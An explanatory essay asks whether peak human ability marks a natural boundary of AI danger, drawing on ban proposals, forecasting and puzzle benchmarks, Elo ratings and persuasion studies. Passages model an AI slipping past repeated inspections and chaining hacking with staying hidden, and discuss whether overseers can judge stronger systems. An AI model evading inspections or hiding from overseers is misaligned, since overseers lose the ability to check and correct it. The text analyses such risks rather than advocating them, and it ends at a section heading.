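# Whether human-level performance marks a natural boundary of AI danger

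## What "human level" and "natural boundary" mean

Since 2025 several groups and legislators have proposed banning artificial intelligence (AI) systems that exceed human ability. They argue that once a machine outperforms people, people can no longer judge its work, stop it or compete with it. Critics argue that this threshold is arbitrary, because ability comes in degrees and in many kinds, and machines already outperform people at some tasks while lagging at others. The dispute matters in practice because a ban needs a prohibition line, a criterion that separates the systems it forbids from those it allows. If danger changes in kind at the human level, that is an obvious place for the line. If it doesn't, legislators need another reason to put the line there, or they should put it somewhere else.

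The best known of the proposals is the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. According to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, its signatories range from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, had argued for a similar limit earlier that year in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, followed in November 2025, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in the US Congress. Superintelligence means, roughly, AI that exceeds all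 humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, though these documents each set the limit differently.

The critics make different objections. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford on the social and economic impact of AI, says in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that no one has a "black line test" for telling superintelligent systems from current ones. He thinks intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, so comparing machines with people is "a fool's errand". A commenter on the forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* comes closer to calling the human level arbitrary, objecting that the phrase suggests a single threshold at which quality changes drastically and puts it at a level that is not in fact decisive. Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that the bill's list of warning signs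 already covers AI in use today. That could be true even if the human level were a perfect natural boundary.

### Which humans

The term "human level" doesn't specify which people a machine is being compared with. Aguirre asks which humans, and at which capabilities. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, also asks about price, because a system might match a person only at enormous cost, or do a slightly worse job so cheaply that it replaces everyone. In the project's example, a machine gives slightly worse haircuts than people do but still puts every hairdresser out of business, and it isn't obvious whether it has reached human level. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call the meaning of human-level AI "elusive and contested". In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually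 all domains, also without specifying which humans. His definition reappears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025).

"Human level" depends on which people an AI system is compared with, and in practice there are five candidates. The first is the median person, who performs better than half the population. The second is the expert, who does the task for a living or at least has long training in it. The third is the best individual, whose performance on a given task defines peak human ability. A system that exceeds this peak is superhuman. The fourth is the large organisation, which ranks above the best individual because it can divide work, run it in parallel and have its members check one another. The fifth is people with tools, which overlaps with the other four because any of them can use a computer.

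The best chess player, the best tax lawyer and the best surgeon are three different people, so a system that beats the best individual at every task has surpassed a combination of abilities that no one person has. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* similarly notes that no human is at human level if the term means being best at everything. A large organisation can come closer to that combination, because it can give each task to whichever member does it best.

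Forecasting is a good area for seeing how these reference points differ, because people and AI systems answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome, and a formula scores their answers. A common formula is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better. The example here is a pipeline from the company Cassi AI that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models.

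AI systems surpassed the median person at forecasting some time ago. In about October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the public's median forecast had fallen from second to 22nd on its leaderboard within a year. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model in the sample. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from the superforecaster median, and that Cassi's system ranked slightly above that median on questions from prediction platforms. This comparison is limited because the human forecasts date from 2024 and the institute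 extrapolates from them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, counts 39 superforecasters who forecast only once, on one day in July 2024.

Cassi did worse against the best individuals. Between January and April 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus put the same 99 questions to ten professional forecasters and to the bots in its tournament, and ranked everyone in one list. All ten professionals finished above Cassi's bot, which came 14th, and nine finished above every bot. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the number of professionals ahead of every bot fell to four in the next round. Metaculus warns that the more entrants a list has, the more likely luck is to put one of them in the wrong place. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, noted in August that a bot was leading another Metaculus tournament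 and that Cassi's was fourth, behind that bot and two people, though he considers such tournaments closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. "Below the best individual" was therefore a fair description in the spring but a less certain one by autumn.

None of these contests set a bot against a large organisation. A prediction market's price pools many people's bets, so it gives a rough idea of what an uncoordinated crowd can do. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price. 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's entry came closest, beating the market when tested on its own (p = 0.004). Dominus thinks this uncorrected figure is worth reporting because other people had publicly singled out the entry beforehand. Whether Cassi's entry is better or worse than the crowd remains open.

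The superforecasters could see the market price when they answered, and de Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Most of the "human" scores above therefore come from people using tools. The scores also show that adding members to a group does not always raise its level. In Wilson's results, the ten best bots, pooled, trailed the professionals by 0.26 points a question, and all 274 bots, pooled, trailed by 12.08.

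Whether AI had reached the human level in forecasting by mid-2026 depends on which humans it is compared with. The answer is yes, roughly, no or unclear for different groups, even though forecasting is a single task with an agreed scoring rule.

For AI in general, *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, defines the reference points most explicitly. It uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. The collective's performance is the best that a well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its best member or through a group of the ideal size. An ASI should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts working together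 on one problem for ten years, and do so about ten times faster or more. That amounts to hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert work in a year or less.

"Exceeds every human" falls between the two definitions. A system could meet the AGI definition and still lose to any competent specialist, or beat every living specialist and still lose to a research field. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at human-expert level, and no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably also count as a form of superintelligence, between their two definitions. They don't name this level because their argument doesn't require it, but anyone drawing a line for prohibition needs a name for it, since much of the dispute over bans concerns systems in this range.

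They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks already, because current systems are. An uneven profile mixes abilities far above the human level with others far below it. A system with such a profile crosses peak human ability at different times for different tasks, so a single moment of crossing can be defined only by deciding how to combine the tasks. They also limit their human collective to the technology of 2010, because better tools would otherwise keep moving the human level. They considered and rejected calling a system superintelligent when it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. That bar would be higher, potentially quite a bit higher, since people who work with AI could keep adding something for a long time.

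### Three things a natural boundary could be

A natural boundary is a point on a scale where something in the world changes, rather than a point people choose by convention. The claim that human level is a natural boundary can mean three different things, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

A natural boundary at human level can mean a jump in ability, in which systems would improve steadily until they were about as good as people and then leap, so that few or none would ever be only slightly better. Kaplan attributes this view to his opponents, whom he describes as expecting a sharp transition from the present course to runaway superintelligence. Forecasting does not show such a pattern so far. Wilson gives the bot team's average score against the Metaculus professionals, where zero would mean equal performance, as −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026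 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The series has no score for the months between the first two figures, so there may have been a leap then, but it would have ended near the professionals' level rather than started from it. One task proves little about the rest. Genewein and colleagues have a more general reason to doubt a jump. They use the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. If the algorithms are ideal, this score rises smoothly with computing power. Real algorithms are not ideal, and Genewein and colleagues allow that actual progress may be jagged.

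"Natural boundary" can also mean that the consequences change at the human level, although ability increases smoothly through it. For example, once a machine surpasses the best human programmer, there may be no person left who can find its mistakes unaided. A claim of this sort needs a mechanism, some process that works on one side of the line and fails on the other. An objection in the discussion of *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* addresses this meaning. Its writer says that being smarter than half of humanity "does not seem to constitute a discrete jump in risks" and sees no reason to find that mark more meaningful than an IQ of 95 or 107. This is persuasive about the median person, but most of the proposals set the boundary at someone more capable, and for the best individual the question is still open.

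Finally, a point can be natural merely because it stands out and people therefore converge on it. Negotiators dividing a territory tend to settle on a river or a line of latitude, even if a line a few miles to either side would serve as well. The economist Thomas Schelling called such places focal points. The human level stands out as few other marks on a scale of machine ability do, and that may be a reason to choose it whether or not danger changes there. This reason is somewhat weaker because people who agree on "human level" may have different reference points among the five in mind, and so agree only on the phrase.

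### Criticality and the 20 percent line

In a nuclear chain reaction, the outcome can change greatly without a jump in the underlying quantity. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. The reaction sustains itself when k is exactly 1. Starting from a single neutron, the expected number after g generations is k to the power g. After a thousand generations, that number is about 0.00004 if k is 0.99, meaning the chain has died out, and about 21,000 and growing if k is 1.01.

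When an experimenter slowly brings two pieces of uranium together, k rises smoothly through 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01, but the behavior of the chain reaction changes sharply at 1. The approach to this boundary shows in the expected total number of neutrons in the chain, counting the original one. That total is 1/(1 − k), which gives 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999, and has no finite value at 1. A measurement of k with an error of a few thousandths would leave an observer unsure which side of the boundary the assembly was on, but the boundary would still exist. Kaplan's complaint about the missing black line test has a similar limit. Being unable to locate a threshold precisely is a serious problem for someone drafting a law, but it is little evidence about whether the threshold exists.

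The legal line on uranium is a different kind of boundary. Natural uranium contains very little of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises the share. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts the threshold between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at 20 percent, while weapon-grade material typically exceeds 90 percent. There is no abrupt physical change at 20 percent, and uranium at 19 percent is nearly the same as uranium at 21 percent. The critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction, grows as enrichment falls until, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains, it becomes too large for a practical, deliverable weapon.

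A report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory traces the 20 percent dividing line in uranium enrichment to technical studies. In *About the Enrichment Limit for Research Reactor Conversion*, Glaser calculated the proliferation potential of research reactor fuel at a range of enrichment levels. He considered both the fresh uranium, which is more useful to a bomb-maker the more enriched it is, and the plutonium that builds up in used fuel. Fuel of low enrichment contains more of the uranium-238 from which plutonium forms. He found the limit of just under 20 percent useful and challenged a trend to reconsider levels above it. Others argue that civilian limits should drop to 10 or 12 percent because material at 19.75 percent could conceivably make a weapon. In *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Cosgrove and Read (2024) find this argument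 unconvincing. They hold that a risk-benefit appraisal should set the limit at a point that permits useful reactors with an acceptable level of proliferation risk.

A line can be a convention and still have good reasons behind it, even if those reasons would support 18 percent or 22 percent nearly as well. Calling the human level "arbitrary" may mean that nothing changes there, which is also true of 20 percent enrichment and did not make that limit useless. Or it may mean that no weighing of costs and risks supports the line, which would be a much more damaging criticism. Supporters of a ban who say that danger changes in kind at the human level have a harder task, because they need to show that it is a threshold like k = 1, where a nuclear chain reaction becomes self-sustaining.

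### A scale with no cliff

A simple model of competition shows what a smooth scale looks like around the point where two sides are equal. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score. If one side's rating is d points higher, its expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

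When d = 0, the power of ten is 1 and the score is 1/2. When d = 200, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), about 0.316, and the score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. A gap of 400 gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The table also gives the odds (the stronger side's expected score divided by the weaker side's) and the slope (how much the expected score rises with another ten rating points).

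| Rating gap d | Expected score | Odds | Gain from 10 more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.014 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.011 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 | 0.005 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 | 0.0006 |

The curve has no sudden jump at parity, so a system one point below its opponent and a system one point above it get practically the same results. But the curve is steepest there, and ten points change the expected result about 25 times as much as they do at a gap of 800. This gives modest support to the view that the human level is special.

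The comfort is modest because the steepness depends partly on the choice of measure. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten from any starting point, so parity is not special when success is measured in odds. Which measure matters depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose an AI system needs to win only one contest in a hundred, as an attacker does who can retry after each failure, and that the contests are independent and have no draws. At parity it is practically certain to succeed. At 800 points below the defender, it wins a single contest about 1 time in 101 but still has a 63 percent chance of at least one win in the hundred. If the system must instead win all hundred contests, for example to get past a hundred inspections unnoticed, its chance is less than one in 10^30 at parity and 37 percent at 800 points above the inspectors. The region where danger rises fastest is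 therefore about 800 points below parity in the first case and about 800 points above it in the second, although no one's ability has changed. Real defenders learn from failed attacks and real inspections are not independent, so the exact figures mean little, but the existence and rough size of the shift are harder to dismiss.

Parity also depends on which human the machine is compared with. If three players are rated 1000, 2000 and 2800, a machine that reaches 2000 would score about 0.997 against the weakest, 0.50 against the middle one and 0.01 against the strongest. As the machine's rating slowly climbs past all three, its score against each player follows a curve of the same shape, but the steep part comes at a different time for each. Across eight billion people, the steep parts are spread over the whole range of human ability.

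Whether humans or AI systems are ahead can depend on how performance is scored. In the spring 2026 tournament, the Metaculus professionals outscored the bot team on 64 percent of the questions, which is an Elo lead of 100 points if each question counts as a game. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. When margins count, the professionals' average lead was 1.25 points a question, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

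The Elo formula gives no support to the idea that ability jumps at the human level, and it could hardly do so, since it assumes a continuous scale. It is also a limited guide to consequences because it describes contests with a winner, and a good deal of harm needs no contest. For example, a system can give bad medical advice without defeating anyone. Where there is a contest, the formula gives the result for a fixed pair of opponents, but a society under threat can replace a weak defender with a stronger one. This could make the best individual's rating more significant than other players' ratings, since a better person is always available against a system below that level. Above it, the only substitutes are teams and people with better tools, and a rating curve cannot show whether those are enough.

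## The argument that peak human ability is an arbitrary point

Critics who call the human level arbitrary usually give one or two reasons. A full case needs five premises, which come from different writers and are not equally strong:

1. Ability is continuous, and nothing in machine learning makes progress stop at the top of the human range.
2. Machines cross the human range at very different speeds, taking decades on some tasks and months on others.
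3. A system's abilities are uneven, so it does not pass the human level at any single moment.
4. The human level moves, because people learn from machines and get better tools.
5. Ability is not danger. Systems weaker than the best people can do harm, and systems far stronger than them can be harmless.

If all five hold, peak human ability is a mark that people have put on the scale because they happen to be standing there.

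### Nothing stops at the top of the human range

The best-known illustration of the first premise comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he draws a line of intelligence on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left, and the line continues to the right. He contrasts it with a shorter line he draws in lectures, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein and which he calls parochial. He places the two humans close together because they have the same brain parts and differ by what he calls engine tweaks, and because a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar scale in *Superintelligence* (2014).

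The diagram combines two claims, that the scale continues past Einstein and that the human part of it is tiny. The case for arbitrariness requires only the first. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, objected to the second and said that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky's answer relies on the giant minds of science fiction, and he admits that this is generalising from fictional evidence.

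Chess gives better evidence that the scale continues past the best human. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program appeared around 1957 with a beginner's rating of about 800. In 2006 Rybka reached 2902, above the 2851 of Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated human. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558. By these figures, ratings rose about 43 points a year until programs passed the best human and about 47 points a year afterward, so the rate hardly changed. The figures are rough, since AI Impacts found no transparent source for the early ratings and the later ones come from a separate list for computers.

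Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collections of AI systems working together. They expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computing to determine where progress ends. They estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, the product of better hardware (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). With extra computing, a machine can also run faster, hold more in working memory and make perfect copies of itself, which a brain can't do. Progress may well stall somewhere, but none of these quantities depends on how well the best human performs, so it would be a coincidence if it stalled exactly there.

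A slowdown near peak human ability could be less of a coincidence for language models, because they learn from text that people wrote. This training rewards a model for matching its examples, none of which come from above the human range. Human graders can't help much either, because they can't reward quality they don't recognise. A system can most easily surpass the people it learns from where something other than a person can score its answers, as the rules of chess do. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that today's reasoning models can automate a field only if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field supplies an exact signal of correctness. If that's right, progress could slow near the top of the human range in fields such as policy advice or literary criticism, which have no such signal.

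This is a good reason to expect some slowing, but it gives little support to the idea that danger changes at the human level. Systems that slowed there would cluster near the ability of their best teachers, which would give people more time to adapt. The slowing may also apply only to quality. A system that reasons no better than an expert can still work much faster and produce much more, and that has been enough to beat the experts in persuasion, where answers can't be scored exactly.

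### Decades for chess, months for unfamiliar games

If the human part of the scale were as small as Yudkowsky drew it, machines would cross it quickly, but on the older tasks they did not. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the crossing at more than 30 years. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 21 years for the video game, and AI Impacts (2020) gives three years for sorting photographs into categories.

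| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner (1957) | above the best player (2006) | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner (1987 or earlier) | above the best player (2017) | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 21 years |
| Image classification | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | under 1 percent (March 2026) | fewer moves than the median player on 96 percent of levels (September 2026) | about 6 months |

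The rows in the table end at different reference points. Only the chess and Go rows end at the best individual, and even there the date depends on the criterion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, nine years before the table's crossing date, but AI Impacts points out that winning one match doesn't show that a machine is stronger overall.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that the player has never seen and that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number taken by people playing the same game for the first time, so blind trial and error scores badly. When the foundation released the games, people could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored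 under 1 percent.

The scores then rose very fast. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, 30.16 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later that month, 99.95 percent for GPT-6 on 2 September and 100 percent for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Part of this rise comes from how the models were connected to the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to the July model's setup, which keep its reasoning from turn to turn and condense a long history. ARC Prize now reports results on both a standard setup, the same for every company's model, and an adapted one with similar features. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the strongest GPT-6 model scores 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup,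 according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November.

So AI reached the human level on these games in September 2026 with one setup and had not reached it by late November with the other. This human level is also modest. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Nobody has published a comparison with the best players. Even so, AI went from almost nothing to better than the median player in half a year, while crossing the whole human range in chess took half a century.

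How fast AI crosses a threshold is weak evidence about whether anything changes there. A nuclear chain reaction becomes self-sustaining when its multiplication factor reaches 1, whether the factor takes ten years or one second to rise from 0.9 to 1.1. Speed does affect how far a new system can pass a threshold before anyone measures it. If test scores can rise from under 8 percent to nearly 100 percent in eight weeks, a regulator who waits for a system to exceed the best human may find that the first one to do so exceeds them by a lot.

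In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that progress may be smooth but still expect thresholds. They point to the human brain, which is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and otherwise much the same. It grew by small steps, yet humans became able to travel to the moon. But they say that nobody knows where the equivalent threshold for AI lies, and they warn against waiting until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task, because there may be very little time left by then. They are among the firmest opponents of building superintelligence, and their argument counts against treating peak human ability as the critical point and supports acting before AI reaches it.

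### Uneven abilities have many crossing points

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue that no level of capability will bring sudden impacts. They imagine a system built like OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that could search the web and run code, but much more competent. Although language models are mediocre at chess, this system would play at a superhuman level by downloading and running a chess engine. It would plausibly satisfy some definitions of AGI, but they expect it would also "fail badly at many real-world tasks". The effects of AI on society will therefore arrive long before any system exceeds people in every respect, and at different times in different industries.

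Machines also surpass people by using different methods. Early champion chess programs won by searching enormous numbers of positions, and probably evaluated each position less accurately than the grandmasters they beat. Go programs that could beat any professional later lost to an amateur who had learned to exploit a flaw in how they evaluated surrounded groups of stones. A system can therefore outperform everyone at a task while lacking a skill that every competent human has, and its score on the task does not show which skill is missing.

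The date when machines pass peak human ability depends on how one combines the tasks, so the possible dates are decades apart. Machines had outperformed the best individual at one task by 2006 at the latest, and they still have not done so at every task.

Harm can have a single threshold even when abilities are uneven. Suppose an attack on a company's network requires finding a flaw, writing a program that exploits it and staying hidden afterwards. A system that is brilliant at the first two and hopeless at hiding will keep getting caught. Once it becomes adequate at hiding, the whole attack starts to work, though its other abilities have barely changed. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about general intelligence, that an AI system could lag behind people in some respects, such as long-term memory, and still make a large practical jump when it gains the last ability it was missing.

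This is a serious answer to the claim that uneven profiles rule out thresholds, but it supports a threshold set by the target's defences, not by peak human ability. Getting past those defences may require much less of the attacker's weakest skill than the best human could manage, or more. A rule that waited for a system to exceed people at its weakest task would also permit it to far exceed them at everything else.

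### The human level moves

Human ability in Go rose after machines surpassed it. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a strong engine became available for free. Decision quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in under two years, about two percentage points above where it had been. Younger players gained the most. Shin and colleagues used a natural experiment to test whether the engine was the cause. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to it, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did.

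In a later study, from 2023, Shin and colleagues found that Go players also made more novel moves once these engines existed, and that novelty was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes the same study as showing a remarkable increase in opening innovation in human games between 2018 and 2021. In chess, AI Impacts suspects that the highest human rating ever recorded, Magnus Carlsen's 2882, would have been lower without machines to learn from.

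Tools can raise the human level much further than study does, which is why Genewein and colleagues call human performance "a moving target". They point out the absurd result that, if people may use any technology they can invent, they can match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task, so no machine could ever exceed them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a different kind of movement, in which people leave the tasks that machines have taken over for ones that machines have not.

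The weakness of this premise is that human ability has moved so little. The same history of Go openings puts AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself by playing against itself, at a rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. By the Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 would score about one point in 1,600 games against it. Improving human decisions by two percentage points does little to close that gap. Some of what the machines know may also be hard to teach to people. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* distinguishes knowledge that people and machines share from knowledge that only machines have, such as a move by which AlphaGo astonished the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Grandmasters have learned some chess concepts extracted from a machine, but *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human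 culture* notes that games remain a rare case of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems.

Human ability changes over time, but this is mostly a problem of definition, which can be solved by fixing a date, a set of tools or both, as Genewein and colleagues did. It would undermine the boundary only if people could improve about as fast as machines. The evidence from games is that people improve a little and then stop, unless they hand the task to a machine.

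### Ability is not danger

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves a given task, from power, which is its ability to change its environment. Unlike capability, power depends on what people connect the system to and let it do, so two copies of one model can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. If danger depends on power, a threshold of ability is at best an indirect measure of danger.

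AI well below the human peak already causes harm. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people who pair automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. A skilled human intruder could have carried out any of them, but more people can now attempt them, and more often.

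Some systems far above peak human ability frighten nobody. Chess engines have been stronger than every human for two decades, and their main effect has been to improve human chess. Genewein and colleagues name AlphaFold, which predicts the shape a protein folds into, as another system that is superhuman in only one field. Neither system can do anything outside its field.

Persuasion is a harder case, because outperforming every human at it sounds dangerous in itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, talked by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted about something unrelated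 to politics. The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare.

Forty-three debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average, so on this task the systems were above peak human ability as far as the experiment could measure. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

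The AI's advantage came from the quantity of text it produced. It wrote 294 words a message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

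In these results, a quarter of an hour with a superhuman persuader shifted paid volunteers' opinions by two points in the long run, which is far from irresistible. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the number of people a message reaches tends to vary much more than its persuasiveness, so a mediocre system with an enormous audience could matter more than a brilliant one with a small audience. But the AI's effect lasted longer than that of the human experts, and people were largely unable to tell its false claims from its true ones, which is worrying if the people being persuaded are responsible for checking the system.

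In biology, the gap between test performance and practical danger has been wider. Language models were already outperforming experts on some biology tests when *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much they helped beginners in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks and 39 sessions, the participants worked alone through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

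So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and a statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated the improvement at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The language models tested are also well over a year old, and newer ones may help more. Still, the trial shows that the system's high score on a biology test was a poor guide to what a novice could do with it, which is enough to support the distinction between ability and danger.

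Defenders of the human level can fairly object that chess engines and AlphaFold are harmless largely because they are narrow. The proposed bans concern systems that would exceed people at nearly everything, including planning, deception and hacking, and nobody has observed such a system. The British cyber centre's finding also fits this view, because the centre said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Those attacks were a larger version of a familiar problem that security teams know how to handle. Danger could rise by degrees below the human peak and change in kind above it, and the evidence from below the peak would not contradict that.

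### Arbitrary on the scale, but perhaps not for people

The level of the best humans can still matter a great deal even if ability is continuous, machines pass people at different speeds and on different tasks, and the human level drifts. This is because humans oversee AI systems and compete with them. Similarly, nothing special happens to a river at a depth of two metres, but someone who can't swim can wade across it at one metre and will drown at two. That difference depends on the wader, so studying only the water would not reveal it.

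People who make this reply accept most of the case for arbitrariness, including the point that a system's position on the scale of ability does not determine how much harm it can do. They argue that harm depends on the capability gap, the difference in ability between the system and the people who judge, restrain or compete with it. On this view, peak human ability is the point beyond which the system is more capable than everyone.

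The claim is that safety depends on judging what an AI system does, stopping or undoing its actions, and holding one's own against it. On this view, people can do each of these jobs as long as some available person at least matches the system in the abilities the job requires. Once the system exceeds every person in those abilities, people can't do the job, and nothing else can do it instead.

The claim that peak human ability marks a natural boundary of AI danger fails if people lose control of AI well before that point, for example because the person on duty is an ordinary employee rather than the world's best. It also fails if people keep control well beyond that point, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it and switching off a machine may take no cleverness. Finally, it fails if teams, tools or other AI systems can do what no individual can. In the first two cases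 there might still be a threshold, but at a different level of ability.

Even if the claim is true, it doesn't set a single boundary for all of AI. A system might exceed its overseers at persuasion years before it exceeds them at engineering, and better tools for people would move the boundary further out. The claim would establish that, for each of these jobs, the relation between people and machines changes close to peak human ability. Whether it does depends on facts about checking, stopping and competing, and the answer may differ among them.

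## Whether people can still judge the work of AI that exceeds them

Nobody can correct a fault that nobody has noticed, so oversight comes before correction. Oversight means people judging whether an AI system's work and conduct are acceptable. The argument that it fails at peak human ability has four steps:

1. Oversight requires telling good work from bad.
2. How well people can do that depends on their own competence at the work.
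3. Once a system exceeds the best person, nobody is competent enough.
4. So oversight fails when AI passes peak human ability.

The argument that people can no longer judge AI once it exceeds them assumes that judging work takes as much ability as producing it. Often it takes less, since someone who knows only the rules of chess can see who has won. Sometimes it takes more, as when a clerk slips one false entry into a thousand pages of accounts and an auditor needs weeks to find it. When judging is easier than producing, people can judge systems somewhat better than themselves, and when it is harder, they lose that ability before the system has caught up with them. Trouble begins exactly at parity only if the two are equally hard, and exactly at peak human ability only if, in addition, the best person alive is doing the judging.

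People often judge others who know more than they do. A patient can't assess a surgeon's technique but can look up how earlier operations went, or ask another surgeon. If an AI system were better than every human, people could still check its results and track record, but they couldn't get a second opinion from an equally skilled human. This is the best reason to think that the top of the human range matters for oversight.

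### Overseers and opponents in games

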